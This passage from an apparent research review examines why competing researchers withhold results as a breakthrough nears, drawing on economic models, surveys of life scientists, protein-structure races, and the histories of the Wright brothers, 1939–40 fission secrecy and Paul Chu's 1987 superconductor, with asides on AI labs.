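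In *Re-incentivizing Discovery*, Banerjee, Goel and Krishnaswamy (2016) studied how to set rewards so that researchers share their progress. Their model allows any number of researchers with different abilities, and projects whose tasks form a single chain or branch. Each task takes a random amount of time, and the first person to publish its solution gets the reward for that task. If all the reward goes to the last task in a chain, everyone keeps their progress secret from the start. Each researcher then has to solve every task alone, and the project can take longer by a factor proportional to the number of researchers.

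Their remedy is to reward each task in proportion to its difficulty. Sharing is then an equilibrium, meaning nobody gains by being the only one to withhold. For a chain of tasks, the rewards can depart somewhat from this proportion, as long as the reward per unit of difficulty for an earlier task is at least a certain fraction of that for any later task. This fraction is the ablest researcher's share of everyone's total ability. It is one half for two equal researchers, in line with Boyer's threshold, and one tenth for ten. With ten equal researchers, the reward for the final task could therefore be ten times that for an equally hard earlier one without ending the sharing.

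In this model, having more competitors makes sharing easier only because the others share. For example, a lab might be one step from the goal, with nine equally fast rivals one step behind it. If the rivals publish whatever they find, one of them will probably soon publish the step that only the leader has, so the leader's chance of winning is 19% if it stays silent and 10% if it publishes. If the rivals keep their progress secret, the leader's chance is 37% if it stays silent and still 10% if it publishes. Staying silent therefore adds 27 percentage points to the leader's chance when the rivals are secretive, about three times the 9 points it adds when they publish.

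This may be why early commitments matter. Banerjee and colleagues study a chain of research tasks with rewards proportional to difficulty. They show that sharing is the only equilibrium if a group of researchers commits to it in advance and is together at least as able as any single researcher. They compare this with the Polymath project, in which a core group of mathematicians committed to working on open problems in public and others then joined.

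The rewards that produce sharing can also draw everyone to the same task, which wastes specialised skills. For ten specialists with ten separate tasks, the paper's formulas give an average time of 5 units if everyone works through the tasks together, and under 3 if each does the task they are best at. A bigger problem for AI is that nobody sets the rewards. A research funder can divide a grant among the stages of a project, but the value of a commercial breakthrough depends mostly on customers and investors.

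In *Communism and the Incentive to Share in Science*, another philosopher, Heesen (2017), independently developed essentially the same game and used it to explain Merton's norm of common ownership. He assumed that the credit for a stage, multiplied by the speed at which a scientist can complete it, never increases from one stage to the next, a condition he calls Proportional Credit. He proved that sharing is then the only equilibrium, even when scientists can't see their rivals' progress. Scientists would therefore share even without a norm or agreement obliging them to.

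Heesen was replying to Michael Strevens, who thinks that sharing before a discovery is a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone would be better off if everyone shared, but each scientist does better by withholding, so scientists need something like a social contract. Strevens also objects that credit for publishable results gives scientists no reason to share raw data or the details of an experiment. Heesen accepts that sharing drops sharply for such material, and suggests giving credit for it too. This matters for AI because a lab can publish an impressive result and leave out most of the method.

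The two positions are closer when a breakthrough is near. Heesen acknowledges that his condition may fail if whoever completes the last stage gets a relatively large share of the credit, which is close to what makes something a breakthrough. In one of his examples, two equally fast scientists compete on a project with two stages, each worth 16 units of credit, and the second stage is three times quicker. If only one of them withholds the first result, that scientist can expect 17 units and the other 15. So both withhold, and each can expect 16 units, the same as if both had shared, but the project takes longer.

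### Changing the assumptions

The race example assumes that the winner takes everything, but the cost of publishing is proportional to the gap between what the winner and the runner-up earn. If the runner-up earns half as much as the winner, publishing with one step left costs 12.5% of V instead of 25%. If both earn the same, it costs nothing. Several AI companies currently sell similar models, so the gap may be small for ordinary improvements. The argument applies much more strongly to an advance that would put one company far ahead of the rest, or that its researchers believe would.

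When one lab is faster than the other, secrecy is worth less at first than it is between equally fast labs, but its value rises more steeply as the breakthrough approaches. If one lab is three times as fast, a secret one-step lead is worth about 0.5% of V with ten steps left, 7% with three and 19% with one. These figures are the same whichever lab leads, but the slower lab gains proportionally more. With one step left, secrecy raises its chance of winning from 25% to 44%, and the faster lab's from 75% to 94%. The slower lab also has more to lose from secrecy if the steps are well rewarded. In another of Heesen's examples, with equal credit for both stages and a rival who shares, the faster scientist loses 0.75 units out of 24 by withholding, and the slower one loses 2.25 out of 8.

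Publishing a step rarely gives rivals all of it. Boyer says that his model exaggerates the harm of publishing, because the scientist in it keeps no advantage from having done the work. Barba Navaretti and colleagues distinguish codified knowledge, which people can write down, from tacit knowledge, which they acquire through experience and can pass on only with some effort, if at all. If a paper gives a rival the step only half the time, the expected harm of publishing halves. Secrecy also protects less if rivals are likely to find or overhear the result anyway. Banerjee and colleagues note that in models of this kind, rivals start each task from scratch, when in practice they may already have done much of the work.

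A lab may not know how far it is from the goal. If it thinks that one step and 19 steps are equally likely, its expected cost of publishing is about 16% of V. That is nearly twice the cost for a lab that knows it has ten steps left, even though ten is the average of one and 19, because the cost rises sharply near the end. Uncertainty therefore favours secrecy, but only if the lab suspects it might be close. Otherwise it will go on publishing. Boyer points out that when Einstein published special relativity in 1905, he wasn't thinking of a more general theory, and he saw the need for one only in 1907. He had no reason to hold back the earlier theory for the sake of the later one.

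*Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (Song and Zhao, 2016) models firms that don't know whether the first of two research stages is possible. Each firm pays to keep trying, cannot see its rival's progress and may give up at any time. In the only symmetric equilibrium, a firm publishes its first-stage solution if it finds it early, but keeps it secret if it finds it later. A firm that goes long enough without a solution gives up. The late solver stays silent because its rival, having seen no success, may soon conclude that the stage is impossible and leave. In this model, the incentive for secrecy grows with time even though the second stage is no closer to completion.

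Gill's *Strategic Disclosure of Intermediate Research Results* shows that a leader may also reveal a promising result to persuade its rival to drop out. The leader may still keep a very good result secret, and it becomes more secretive as disclosure gives more away. A firm that is behind can use disclosure to lengthen the race and gain time to catch up, according to *Disclosure and investment as strategies in the patent race*.

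Competition from a rival is sometimes a reason to publish sooner. *Researchers' Dilemma* (Bobtcheff, Bolte and Mariotti) considers researchers who have already had a breakthrough and must decide how long to develop it before publishing. Waiting improves the work, but somebody else may publish first. A lab that has reached its final goal and wants recognition is in much the same position, so it has good reason to announce the result quickly. If it wants a commercial lead instead, it can announce the result and keep the method secret.

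## Do scientists measurably share less when they compete?

If the models are right, competing researchers should hold back partial results, especially when a large prize is close. Most tests of this have been surveys of life scientists, who often need cells, data or unpublished details from other laboratories and so have many chances to refuse each other's requests.

### How often scientists withhold

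In an early survey of life-science faculty, Blumenthal (1997) concluded that withholding research results was not widespread, though it was more common among the most productive and entrepreneurial scientists. Five years later, Eric Campbell and colleagues published more worrying results from 1,240 geneticists and 600 other life scientists at the 100 American universities that received the most money from the National Institutes of Health. Of the geneticists who had asked other academics for information, data or materials behind a published finding, 47% had been refused at least once in three years, according to Harvard Gazette's *Study examines data withholding in academic genetics* (2002).

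Most individual requests still succeeded. *Where Excludability Matters* (Walsh, Cho and Cohen, 2007) puts the share of requests refused in Campbell's survey at about 10%. The two figures are compatible because a scientist who makes seven requests, each with a 10% chance of refusal, has about an even chance of being refused at least once.

Scientists hold back unpublished work too. Blumenthal's group asked more than 1,800 life scientists whether they had left unpublished information out of conversations or talks (ScienceBlog, *Studies examine withholding of scientific data among researchers trainees*, 2006). About 44% of the geneticists and 32% of the others said they had (HealthDay, *Secrecy Becoming Common in Scientific Research*). *Data withholding and the next generation of scientists* describes a 2003 survey of 1,077 doctoral students and postdoctoral fellows, 23% of whom said that someone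 had refused them material connected with published research.

People may not report their own refusals accurately. In the survey by Walsh and colleagues, academics said 18% of their requests to other academics had failed, but they admitted to turning down only 6% of the requests they received from other academics. *Mine, Yours, Ours?* avoids this problem by checking published papers on human genetic variation. It found that 23.2% of the datasets were unavailable on publication and 16.6% remained unavailable after repeated emails. Often the paper gave only summary statistics. The check did not measure competition, however, so some of the missing data may be due to carelessness or lack of time.

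### Competition or patents?

By the early 2000s, many scholars worried that university patents were restricting research. Walsh and colleagues surveyed 507 academic biomedical researchers to find out whether patents or scientific rivalry explained refused requests. Of these, 414 came from a random sample with a 40% response rate, and the other 93 worked on three heavily patented proteins. The figures here come from a January 2007 draft of the paper.

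Each additional competing laboratory lowered a scientist's odds of getting a requested material by about 6%. Since 81% of the most recent requests had succeeded, that is a fall of roughly one percentage point. If the same effect held for ten extra laboratories, the chance of success would drop to about 70%. Patents mattered very little. A patent on a material had no significant effect on whether a scientist got it, few researchers checked for patents, and nobody reported abandoning a line of research because of one.

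The scientists who received the requests reported a similar pattern. Each additional competitor was associated with about 8% more refusals, though the average scientist received 14 requests over two years and refused only about one. Scientists with more publications also refused more often, as did those who received many requests relative to their budget. Some of these refusals may be due more to the work of preparing a sample than to rivalry. Walsh and colleagues also suggest that scientists in a crowded field are less likely to know the person asking, which would make refusing easier.

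Even so, refusals held up research and led to an average of just over one abandoned project a year for every ten researchers. Competition also discouraged people from starting projects. When respondents explained why they had decided against a project, 29% said the number of groups already working on something similar was an important reason, while 3% said the same of patents.

In the survey, academics failed to get 33% of what they asked of industry researchers, nearly twice the rate for requests to other academics. They turned down a similar share, 31%, of requests from industry. In a later review, *Real Impediments to Academic Biomedical Research*, Cohen and Walsh (2008) concluded that scientists shut others out more readily through secrecy or withholding materials than through patents. Secrecy is also closer than patenting to how an AI company protects a training recipe.

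### Private requests and public talks

A scientist may share a result privately with a colleague but avoid presenting it at a conference, or the reverse. *Specific and General Information Sharing Among Competing Academic Researchers* (Haeussler, Jiang and colleagues, 2013) studied the two decisions separately, using a 2007 survey of 1,173 life scientists at universities and public research organisations in Germany and the United Kingdom. Respondents rated, on five-point scales, how tough the competition was in their field and how far they agreed with four statements about sharing, two on private requests and two on presenting unpublished results in public.

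Scientists who saw more competition were less willing to share in both ways, after Haeussler and colleagues allowed for age, rank, team size, publications and other differences. The effect was small. The raw correlations between competition and the four answers were 0.05 to 0.08 in size, and a correlation of 0.08 accounts for less than 1% of the variation between people. The result for public sharing narrowly lost statistical significance when the researchers kept only the clearest question of each kind.

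Other differences fit the idea that private sharing depends on expecting a favour in return. Professors, who almost always had permanent posts, were more willing to answer requests than junior colleagues who might soon leave academia. They were not significantly more willing to present unpublished work, which brings credit and feedback without relying on returned favours. Members of large teams answered more requests but presented less, perhaps because they could get feedback from colleagues nearby. Scientists who thought patents mattered for their reputation shared less both privately and publicly, especially in public, where disclosure can prevent the inventor from getting a patent.

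Only 13% of the publishing scientists and 20% of the inventors the team contacted replied, although early and late respondents gave similar answers. A larger problem is that the surveys of withholding compare different people at one moment. They do not follow a team as it approaches its goal, when theory predicts the steepest fall in sharing. A scientist in a competitive field may have been just as guarded on the first day of the project.

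Fields also differ in ways that competition may not explain. Thursby, Haeussler and colleagues (2018), in *Prepublication Disclosure of Scientific Results*, surveyed 7,103 academics in nine fields. In seven of them, most scientists disclosed results before publication. Computer science was an exception, at about 40%, according to Physics World's *Most researchers disclose their results before publication*. The figure for engineers was 55%. Information scientist Carol Tenopir noted that publishers in some fields prohibit early sharing, so a low figure doesn't necessarily mean that researchers fear rivals. Thursby and colleagues left open whether the kind of problem a field works on shapes its norms and competition.

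### What racing does to speed and quality

The economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein used records of what scientists did instead of asking them. They studied structural biology, in which researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and other large molecules. These projects are expensive, and rivals can easily use the results. Researchers once had an informal rule against starting on a protein that someone else was known to be working on, but it broke down as the field grew and became more competitive. Most journals now require authors to deposit their structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank.

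In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used facts that scientists would have known in advance, such as how many papers already existed on a protein, to predict how many citations its structure would receive. They called this prediction the structure's potential. Structures at the 90th percentile of potential were 60% more likely to be the subject of a race than those at the 10th. Teams finished the high-potential structures more than two months faster, but the quality of these structures was about 0.7 standard deviations lower, roughly the difference between an average structure and one at the edge of the bottom quarter. The quality scores are objective measures, such as the finest detail the X-ray data can resolve.

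Structures of important proteins might be lower in quality because those proteins are harder to work on. To test this, Hill and Stein looked at government-funded groups whose job was to fill gaps in the archive, and which published only about a fifth of their structures in journals. If difficulty were the whole explanation, the quality of important structures would have fallen as much in these groups as among other scientists. It fell more among the other scientists, who had more reason to care about being first. In a separate experiment, Hill and Stein described hypothetical projects to researchers in several fields and randomly varied how competitive the projects seemed. Researchers who thought a project was very competitive said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks.

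Later teams made up most of the lost quality, but they usually had to run a new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that these experiments have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since the archive opened in 1971.

*Race to the Bottom* shows that competition can make finished results public sooner, because teams release their structures when they publish. It doesn't measure how much researchers told their rivals before publishing, so its finding is compatible with the surveys, in which competition was associated with less sharing of unfinished work.

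### How much does the second team lose?

In many models of research races, only the first team to finish gets anything. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, tested this assumption with the same archive. Scientists upload a structure around the time they submit their paper, and the archive keeps it confidential until publication, usually for two to six months. If two teams upload the same structure before either version is public, neither can have copied the other. Hill and Stein found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017. They compared the team whose structure came out first with the team it beat, or "scooped".

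Over five years, scooped papers received 21% fewer citations than the winners, or about 44% of the pair's total. In a winner-takes-all model, they would receive none. Winning projects were published 88% of the time, and scooped projects were only 2.6 percentage points less likely to be published, but they were 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. Winners tended to have slightly stronger records beforehand, but adjusting for this changed the results little.

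If second place is worth 79% as much as first, as the citations suggest, a team gains much less from secrecy. In the earlier model of two labs, a lab that publishes with one step left would then give up about 5% of the prize instead of 25%.

Losses varied widely around the average, though. Papers that came out within a month of the winner lost no citations, while those about eight months behind lost half. Some of the slower papers may have been weaker to begin with. Reputation also mattered. A well-known laboratory that beat a little-known one received 65% of the pair's citations, but a little-known laboratory that beat a well-known one received only 46%.

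Counting citations to one paper also leaves out part of the harm of losing a race. Scientists who lost received 20% fewer citations to the work they published over the next five years, and those early in their careers received 34% fewer. Protein structures are rarely patentable, so winning a race rarely brought a monopoly. The way scientists divide citations is therefore weak evidence of how customers would divide their spending after a commercial breakthrough.

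These teams had all finished before they learned that they had lost. Hill and Stein also found 1,778 structures whose teams had collected their data but not yet uploaded a result when a rival's came out. The teams that carried on took 1.4 years longer than those beaten at the last moment. They put more structures into their papers and wrote more about what the protein does. They were also more likely to use a method that takes a similar known structure as a template, such as the one the winner had just published. Publishing does help rivals, but here the help came too late for them to take priority from the winner. The archive's dates are unusually detailed, showing when each team had data and when it finished, but they do not record what the team told colleagues in between.

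Scientists greatly overestimate how likely they are to be scooped and how much it would hurt them. Hill and Stein surveyed 822 structural biologists, who put the chance of being scooped between submitting a paper and publishing it at 27%, when in the archive it was about 3%. The biologists also expected a scooped paper to lose 59% of its citations, nearly three times the real figure. If labs in the two-lab model overestimated their losses by as much, they would expect to lose about 15% of the prize by publishing with one step left, instead of 5%.

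This fear may help explain why 80% of them rarely or never circulated a preprint, a version of a paper that researchers post before a journal publishes it. Biologists who post preprints seldom report harm. *Technical and social issues influencing the adoption of preprints* cites a survey by bioRxiv, the main preprint site for biology, in which about 2% of respondents said they had lost credit for being first or their choice of journal because they posted. But scientists who expect to lose a race may never post, so the risk could be higher for the results they withhold.

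## When did researchers stop sharing because a breakthrough was near?

For a few famous discoveries, historians can trace decisions about what to share because the people involved left letters, telegrams and notebooks. These records are useful because researchers rarely survey a team in the weeks before it succeeds. The Wright brothers became secretive when they hoped to sell an aeroplane. Physicists held back papers on uranium in 1940 because they feared a German atomic bomb. In 1987, a physicist with a new superconductor tried to stop rivals from learning its composition before his paper came out, and is rumoured to have put a false formula in the manuscript.

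### The Wright brothers

Before anyone had flown a powered aeroplane, experimenters told each other much of what they learned. *The Airplane as an Open-Source Invention* (Meyer, 2013) describes people in many countries who published their results, wrote to and visited each other, and copied earlier designs. They took out hundreds of patents before 1900 but treated them like publications. Probably few of them expected to make much money from a machine that didn't work yet, so they lost little by sharing their ideas.

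Wilbur Wright ran a bicycle business in Dayton, Ohio, with his brother Orville. He joined this community in May 1900 by writing to Octave Chanute, a Chicago engineer who passed news between American and European experimenters. Wilbur wrote that he was not seeking profit and that the problem of flight might be too great for one person to solve. Chanute replied within days with advice and suggested places to test a glider. In 1901 Chanute visited the brothers, and Wilbur lectured on their gliding results to a society of engineers in Chicago.

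The brothers' main advance was a way to control the machine. The pilot twisted the wings so that one side lifted more than the other, which kept the aircraft level or tipped it into a turn. Their 1902 glider combined this with a movable rudder and flew so well that the main things missing were an engine and propellers.

The Wright brothers began to share less at about this point. Samuel Langley, who was building a powered machine at the Smithsonian Institution, heard about their glider from Chanute and tried to meet them, but they politely evaded him, according to *Open Source Philosophy and the Dawn of Aviation* (2012). In 1903 they applied for a patent on the wing-twisting and rudder system, and that December they flew with an engine. According to WIPO's *The role of patents in the history of aviation*, the brothers withdrew from the open community when they realised that their invention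 could work and had commercial potential. On 1 January 1904 Chanute wrote to Wilbur that he supposed the brothers had feared that an account of their flights would lead to requests for pictures, descriptions or methods.

The Wrights hoped to sell their machine to governments. In January 1905 they wrote to a British officer, Colonel Capper, suggesting that a government with their machine and instruction might have a lead of several years over governments that waited (described in Dayton History Books). That lead depended on secrecy, so publishing the details would have destroyed part of what the brothers were selling. Wilbur Wright (1906), in *Wilbur Wright to Octave Chanute*, called the idea of concealment "very repugnant", since the invention might be "stale and useless" before the public saw it. But the brothers went on refusing requests for photographs, as they told an English correspondent,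 and they did not fly between October 1905 and May 1908.

Secrecy also made the machine hard to sell. An army that hadn't seen it fly had good reason to doubt it, but a public flight would have let competitors study it. Wright (1908) told Chanute in January that the brothers' real difficulty had been convincing army officials that an aeroplane could be practical. He thought French experimenters' failures had hurt the brothers more than their successes had, and that the pilot Henri Farman's death in a fall would cost them thousands of dollars. In the earlier model of two labs, a rival's setback can only help the leader, but the Wrights still had to persuade customers that an aeroplane was worth buying.

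Later in 1908, once they had contracts in the United States and France, the Wright brothers flew in public. Other people soon started making aeroplanes, and the Wrights used their patent to sue competitors.

In January 1910 the New York World quoted Chanute as saying that the idea of adjusting the wings for balance was well known before the Wrights began, and Wright (1910) wrote to ask whether this was really his view. In *Octave Chanute to Wilbur Wright*, Chanute replied that the brothers had been mistaken to stay out of prize contests and to sue others. He feared that "the desire for great wealth" had warped Wilbur's judgement. He also resented a speech in which Wilbur said that Chanute had "turned up" in Dayton in 1901, although Wilbur had written to him first.

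On 29 January Wright answered that Chanute had never hinted, in 1901 or the five years afterwards, that the brothers' control system was already known, and that no book by Chanute or the other pioneers mentioned such a system. In April Wright tried to save the friendship. Chanute, who died that November, replied in May that the January letter had hurt him and that he had always described the brothers as original investigators.

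Greed therefore only partly explains the quarrel, because both men were also arguing about credit. WIPO adds that the Wrights had relied on Chanute's aeroplane design. That is reasonable for the braced double wing, but the brothers' patent covered the control system, which was their own work.

### Uranium research in 1939 and 1940

In December 1938, chemists in Berlin found that a uranium nucleus can split when a neutron strikes it. This process, called fission, releases a great deal of energy. If each split also released two or more neutrons, those neutrons could split more nuclei, and the resulting chain reaction might power a reactor or a bomb.

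Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis, had worried about chain reactions since 1933. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in a few friendly countries show dangerous results only to each other, but leading British scientists found secrecy alien. After the discovery of fission, he tried again from New York. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart used the participants' papers and interviews to reconstruct what followed. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, responded to Szilard's first approach with "Nuts!" Fermi thought that a chain reaction was unlikely and that the cautious course was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it more cautious to assume that it would happen.

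On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose team in Paris was about to look for neutrons from fission. In his reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilard described the letter as a clear proposal that nobody should publish if fission turned out to release neutrons and make a chain reaction possible. But in the letter itself he wrote only that steps against publication might perhaps be necessary, and that he would send a cable if anyone agreed on them. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot about his own uranium work without mentioning secrecy. No cable came, so Joliot's team assumed Szilard had dropped the idea. In mid-March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

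Fermi and Szilard had independently found the same thing. They sent their papers to Physical Review on 16 March, the day after German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia. Szilard and another Hungarian physicist, Edward Teller, then persuaded a reluctant Fermi to ask the journal to delay publication. When the French paper appeared, Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep, but Szilard pointed out that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons released per fission, which would determine whether a chain reaction was possible.

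On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, another émigré, cabled Paris with a fuller plan. Researchers would send papers to journals as usual, which would establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. Copies would go privately to cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Two prominent British physicists promised support. Niels Bohr agreed despite his doubts, and a competing group in Washington promised to withhold its future papers. Joliot's team replied that the plan was "very reasonable but comes too late", and soon afterwards said they would publish. On 22 April the journal Nature printed their estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5).

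The French had several reasons to refuse. Joliot disliked secrecy on principle. His team thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all, and expected industrial power much sooner. To raise money for that, they needed to be first with their discoveries. They also doubted that every laboratory would keep to the agreement, particularly since the proposal seemed to come from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. They had also seen an American press release about the Washington group's work, which made them think the main facts were already leaking out. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the official American history of the bomb project, attributes the refusal to a letter in *Physical Review*, but the French telegram cites the press release.

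One refusal was enough to defeat the effort at secrecy because German physicists could learn from a single published paper what everyone else was hiding. The groups that had stayed silent would then have given up credit for their work without keeping it secret. Eugene Wigner, who was helping Szilard, had already warned that American scientists might suffer if others published and they did not. Szilard still wanted to withhold the American papers, arguing that Joliot would eventually have to join because the Americans could read Joliot's results but he could not read theirs. But George Pegram, the senior physicist at Columbia who had the final say, decided that secrecy was hopeless, and the American papers were published too.

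The French estimate convinced many physicists that chain reactions were a real possibility. In Germany, scientists wrote to the education ministry and the War Office about it, and in Britain George Thomson decided to warn his government. Weart concludes that the paper set off officially supported research in both countries, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

### Why the second attempt worked

When war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but American journals continued to print papers on it. In February 1940 Szilard withheld his own paper on how a reactor could work, and he later persuaded a few colleagues to withhold theirs.

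One of the withheld results concerned carbon. The reactor they were planning needed a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them, and Fermi and Herbert Anderson had measured carbon's absorption and found it low enough. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard suggested keeping the measurement secret, but agreed after Pegram also asked him. Later that year German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon absorbs too many neutrons. They turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen, and never got enough of it. Publishing the American figure would at least have given the Germans a reason to check their own, and Weart thinks it could conceivably have changed the course of the war.

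Persuading scientists one at a time to withhold their results left some out. In late May, Louis Turner at Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into a new element, later named plutonium, which would also undergo fission. Szilard persuaded him to delay publishing it. But in June, Physical Review published an experiment by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had shown the first step of the same process without seeing its connection with fission. Scientists as far away as Britain protested the publication.

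Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, found a more reliable method. He proposed a censorship committee at the National Research Council, a body of leading American scientists, and chaired the committee's uranium group. (Smyth dates the proposal to April 1940, while Weart puts it around the beginning of June.) Breit then wrote to journal editors, asking them to send him papers on fission before printing them. His committee read each paper, cleared the harmless ones for publication and sent the rest only to a limited number of researchers. Within a few weeks it controlled all American publication on fission, well over a year before the United States entered the war.

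By then German troops were overrunning France, and the danger no longer seemed remote. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a plan six months earlier. Scientists in the countries at war had also stopped publishing, so the Americans had less reason to fear that someone else would publish first. And Breit needed only a few editors to cooperate, whom he could approach as a representative of a national body, while Szilard had needed a promise from every laboratory in 1939.

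Breit also reduced what authors lost by waiting. He expected to publish their papers eventually, with the original dates and an acknowledgement of their public spirit. Authors could therefore keep their claim to credit while delaying disclosure, though the models of research races usually treat credit and disclosure as a single choice. In an example from APS News (2024), Berkeley researchers submitted two papers on the discovery of plutonium in January and March 1941, and Physical Review printed them only after the war. Two of the researchers, McMillan and Glenn Seaborg, still shared the 1951 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

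But outsiders could see that the papers had stopped. Time reported that Physical Review now came out once a month instead of twice, because there was so little new research that wasn't secret. In the Soviet Union, Georgy Flyorov had a personal reason to notice. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had published a short report in Physical Review on their discovery that uranium sometimes splits without a neutron striking it, and he might have expected American physicists to respond.

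In the usual account, Flyorov was serving in the air force in early 1942 when he looked through foreign journals in a library in Voronezh. He found no replies to his work and almost nothing on fission from the leading physicists. From these public sources he correctly concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb in secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. A similar account by the Soviet physicist Igor Golovin, which the bookseller's blog JF Ptak Science Books quotes at second hand, also says the American silence helped convince the Soviets. It is unclear how much Flyorov's letter mattered, because Soviet spies had already obtained British documents about a bomb in 1941.

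### The 1987 superconductor manuscript

Superconductors carry electricity without resistance, but until 1986 every known one worked only below about 23 kelvin (23 degrees above absolute zero). That year Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory in Zurich, reported signs of superconductivity up to 35 kelvin in a copper oxide. The next target was 77 kelvin, the boiling point of liquid nitrogen, which is cheap and easy to handle.

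At first, competing groups traded results. On 4 December 1986, Paul Chu of the University of Houston announced at a conference in Boston that he had reproduced the IBM finding. Chu, Deng and Lv (2015), in *Hole-Doped Cuprate High Temperature Superconductors*, recall that this prompted Koichi Kitazawa of Tokyo to reveal that his colleagues had reproduced it too. Kitazawa then told Chu which compound in the mixture was responsible for the superconductivity. The same day, Chu showed a former student, Maw-Kuen Wu of the University of Alabama in Huntsville, unpublished signs of superconductivity at about 70 kelvin and persuaded him to join the search.

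They became more guarded in January. Chu filed a patent application on the 12th, at the urging of his dean and the university's lawyer, that included a compound of yttrium, barium, copper and oxygen. Wu's team made this compound on the 29th and found that it superconducted at about 93 kelvin. Ashburn, a member of the team, later told UAH, the Alabama university, that he had been "scared to say anything over the phone". Chu sent two manuscripts on 5 February to the journal Physical Review Letters, which published them on 2 March.

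Until then Chu refused to reveal the exact composition, which Time attributed to his wish to protect the patent. Chu and colleagues give a different reason, though both could be true. Chu had asked the journal's editor, first by phone and then in his cover letter, to make sure that nobody released or tested the information before publication, because he wanted time to correct possible mistakes and identify the material. He feared that an error of this size would end his career in superconductivity.

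According to another story physicists tell, the manuscript gave the formula with Yb, the symbol for ytterbium, in place of Y, for yttrium, and Chu corrected it in the proofs, the final copy that an author checks before printing. An anonymous contributor to the forum discussion *Deliberately holding up the review process while you quickly publish your own* says Chu made the substitution on purpose because he expected the referees to tell their friends. In other tellings it was a typing mistake. The symbols differ by only one letter, and Chu could have corrected the proofs in either case, so the correction doesn't show whether the substitution was deliberate. The history by Chu and colleagues describes the cover letter but doesn't mention the substitution.

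Writing ytterbium in place of yttrium would have been a risky trick, because a rival who followed the false formula might have found a superconductor anyway. Chu and colleagues list ytterbium among the elements that can replace yttrium in the compound and still give superconductivity at more than 90 kelvin, though nobody knew this in early February.

Whether or not Chu meant to mislead anyone, the rumour was believable because the people best able to check a surprising result are often direct competitors. This superconductor was also unusually easy to copy, so even a few days' warning to a rival could have mattered. Paul Grant, then at IBM, reproduced it within 48 hours, according to Physics Today's *Bell Labs Wins Long-Running Patent Battle over High-Tc Superconductor* (2000). The structural biologists who overestimated their risk of losing a race during peer review worked on projects that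 took much longer to repeat.

Other researchers have admitted to similar tactics. Caroline Whitbeck, a philosopher writing in Physics Today (2004), knew of some who feared theft by reviewers and had left information out of their manuscripts, or put in false statements that they planned to correct in proof. She objected that this hampers honest reviewers and makes the research record less trustworthy. A referee cannot properly check a formula that the manuscript misstates. Some researchers instead announced their results to the press before a journal had printed them. Greene's *Is Quality a Casualty in the Race to Publish?* describes an IBM advance in superconducting films that most scientists learned of from newspapers, six weeks before the details were available. Such an announcement establishes priority without revealing the method, but leaves other experts little to check.

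In the following months Chu received ten honorary degrees and 18 awards, and by 1993 he was running a $22.3 million research complex in Houston, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trapped in His Own Shadow* (1993). Some people thought he got too much of the credit. A reader's letter in The Scientist's *Letters* argued in 1988 that the discovery belonged to Wu's team in Alabama. An article by Garisto (2023) for the American Physical Society originally said that Chu's team made the compound first, and now carries a correction. The 1987 Nobel Prize went to Bednorz and Müller, whose discovery at IBM came first and opened up the field. That is a simpler explanation for Chu not sharing the prize than the speculation, passed on by one forum contributor, that the ytterbium story had cost him a share.

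The American patent went to Bell Labs. Wu and Chu's sample was a mixture, and they had not yet identified which part was superconducting. Several groups raced to do so and found the same structure. Bell Labs applied for its patent in March 1987 and won the contest in 1999, after the Patent Office had spent twelve years comparing the records of Bell Labs, IBM, the US Naval Research Laboratory and Houston. Chu was in much the same position as the leading lab in the earlier model when one step remained. Publishing earned him credit for the discovery but also helped his rivals take the last step. He might have lost the patent even if he had not published, since rivals had started work before 2 March and thought they could easily guess the composition.

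### Comparing the three groups

| | Wright brothers | Fission physicists | Paul Chu |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did they close? | After the 1902 glider, about a year before powered flight | In 1940, over two years before the first reactor | In early 1987, between discovery and publication |
| Whom did they keep out? | Other inventors, and governments that had not paid | Mainly Germany | Rival laboratories, and possibly the journal's referees |
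| When did they share again? | 1908 | After the war | 2 March 1987 |
| What did they gain? | Time to seek a buyer | Germany did not learn that carbon would work | Credit for the discovery |
| What did it cost them? | Years of disbelief from buyers, and strained relations with Chanute | A clue for the Soviet Union | Suspicion about the manuscript |

Secrecy in these cases depended heavily on how many people knew the secret. The Wrights could keep their control system secret on their own because nobody else had it. Chu needed his collaborators, an editor and a few referees to keep quiet, but only for about a month. In 1939 physicists on both sides of the Atlantic could make the same measurements, so any one group could end the secrecy for all of them by publishing. These cases are famous partly because of the secrecy, so they can't show how often researchers stop sharing as a breakthrough approaches.

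The timing also fits the theory that secrecy becomes more attractive near the goal, as long as nearness is judged by what the researchers themselves believed. The Wrights stopped sharing when little more than the engine was missing. Chu traded results in December and withheld the formula in February. Fermi and Joliot wanted to publish in 1939 largely because they thought a bomb was remote or impossible. That view became much harder to defend in the spring of 1940, when physicists in America and Britain found that carbon would work in a reactor, that a reactor could produce plutonium, and that they could separate enough of the rare uranium-235 to make a bomb. None of these findings appeared in a journal at the time.

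## When did open research norms survive a race?

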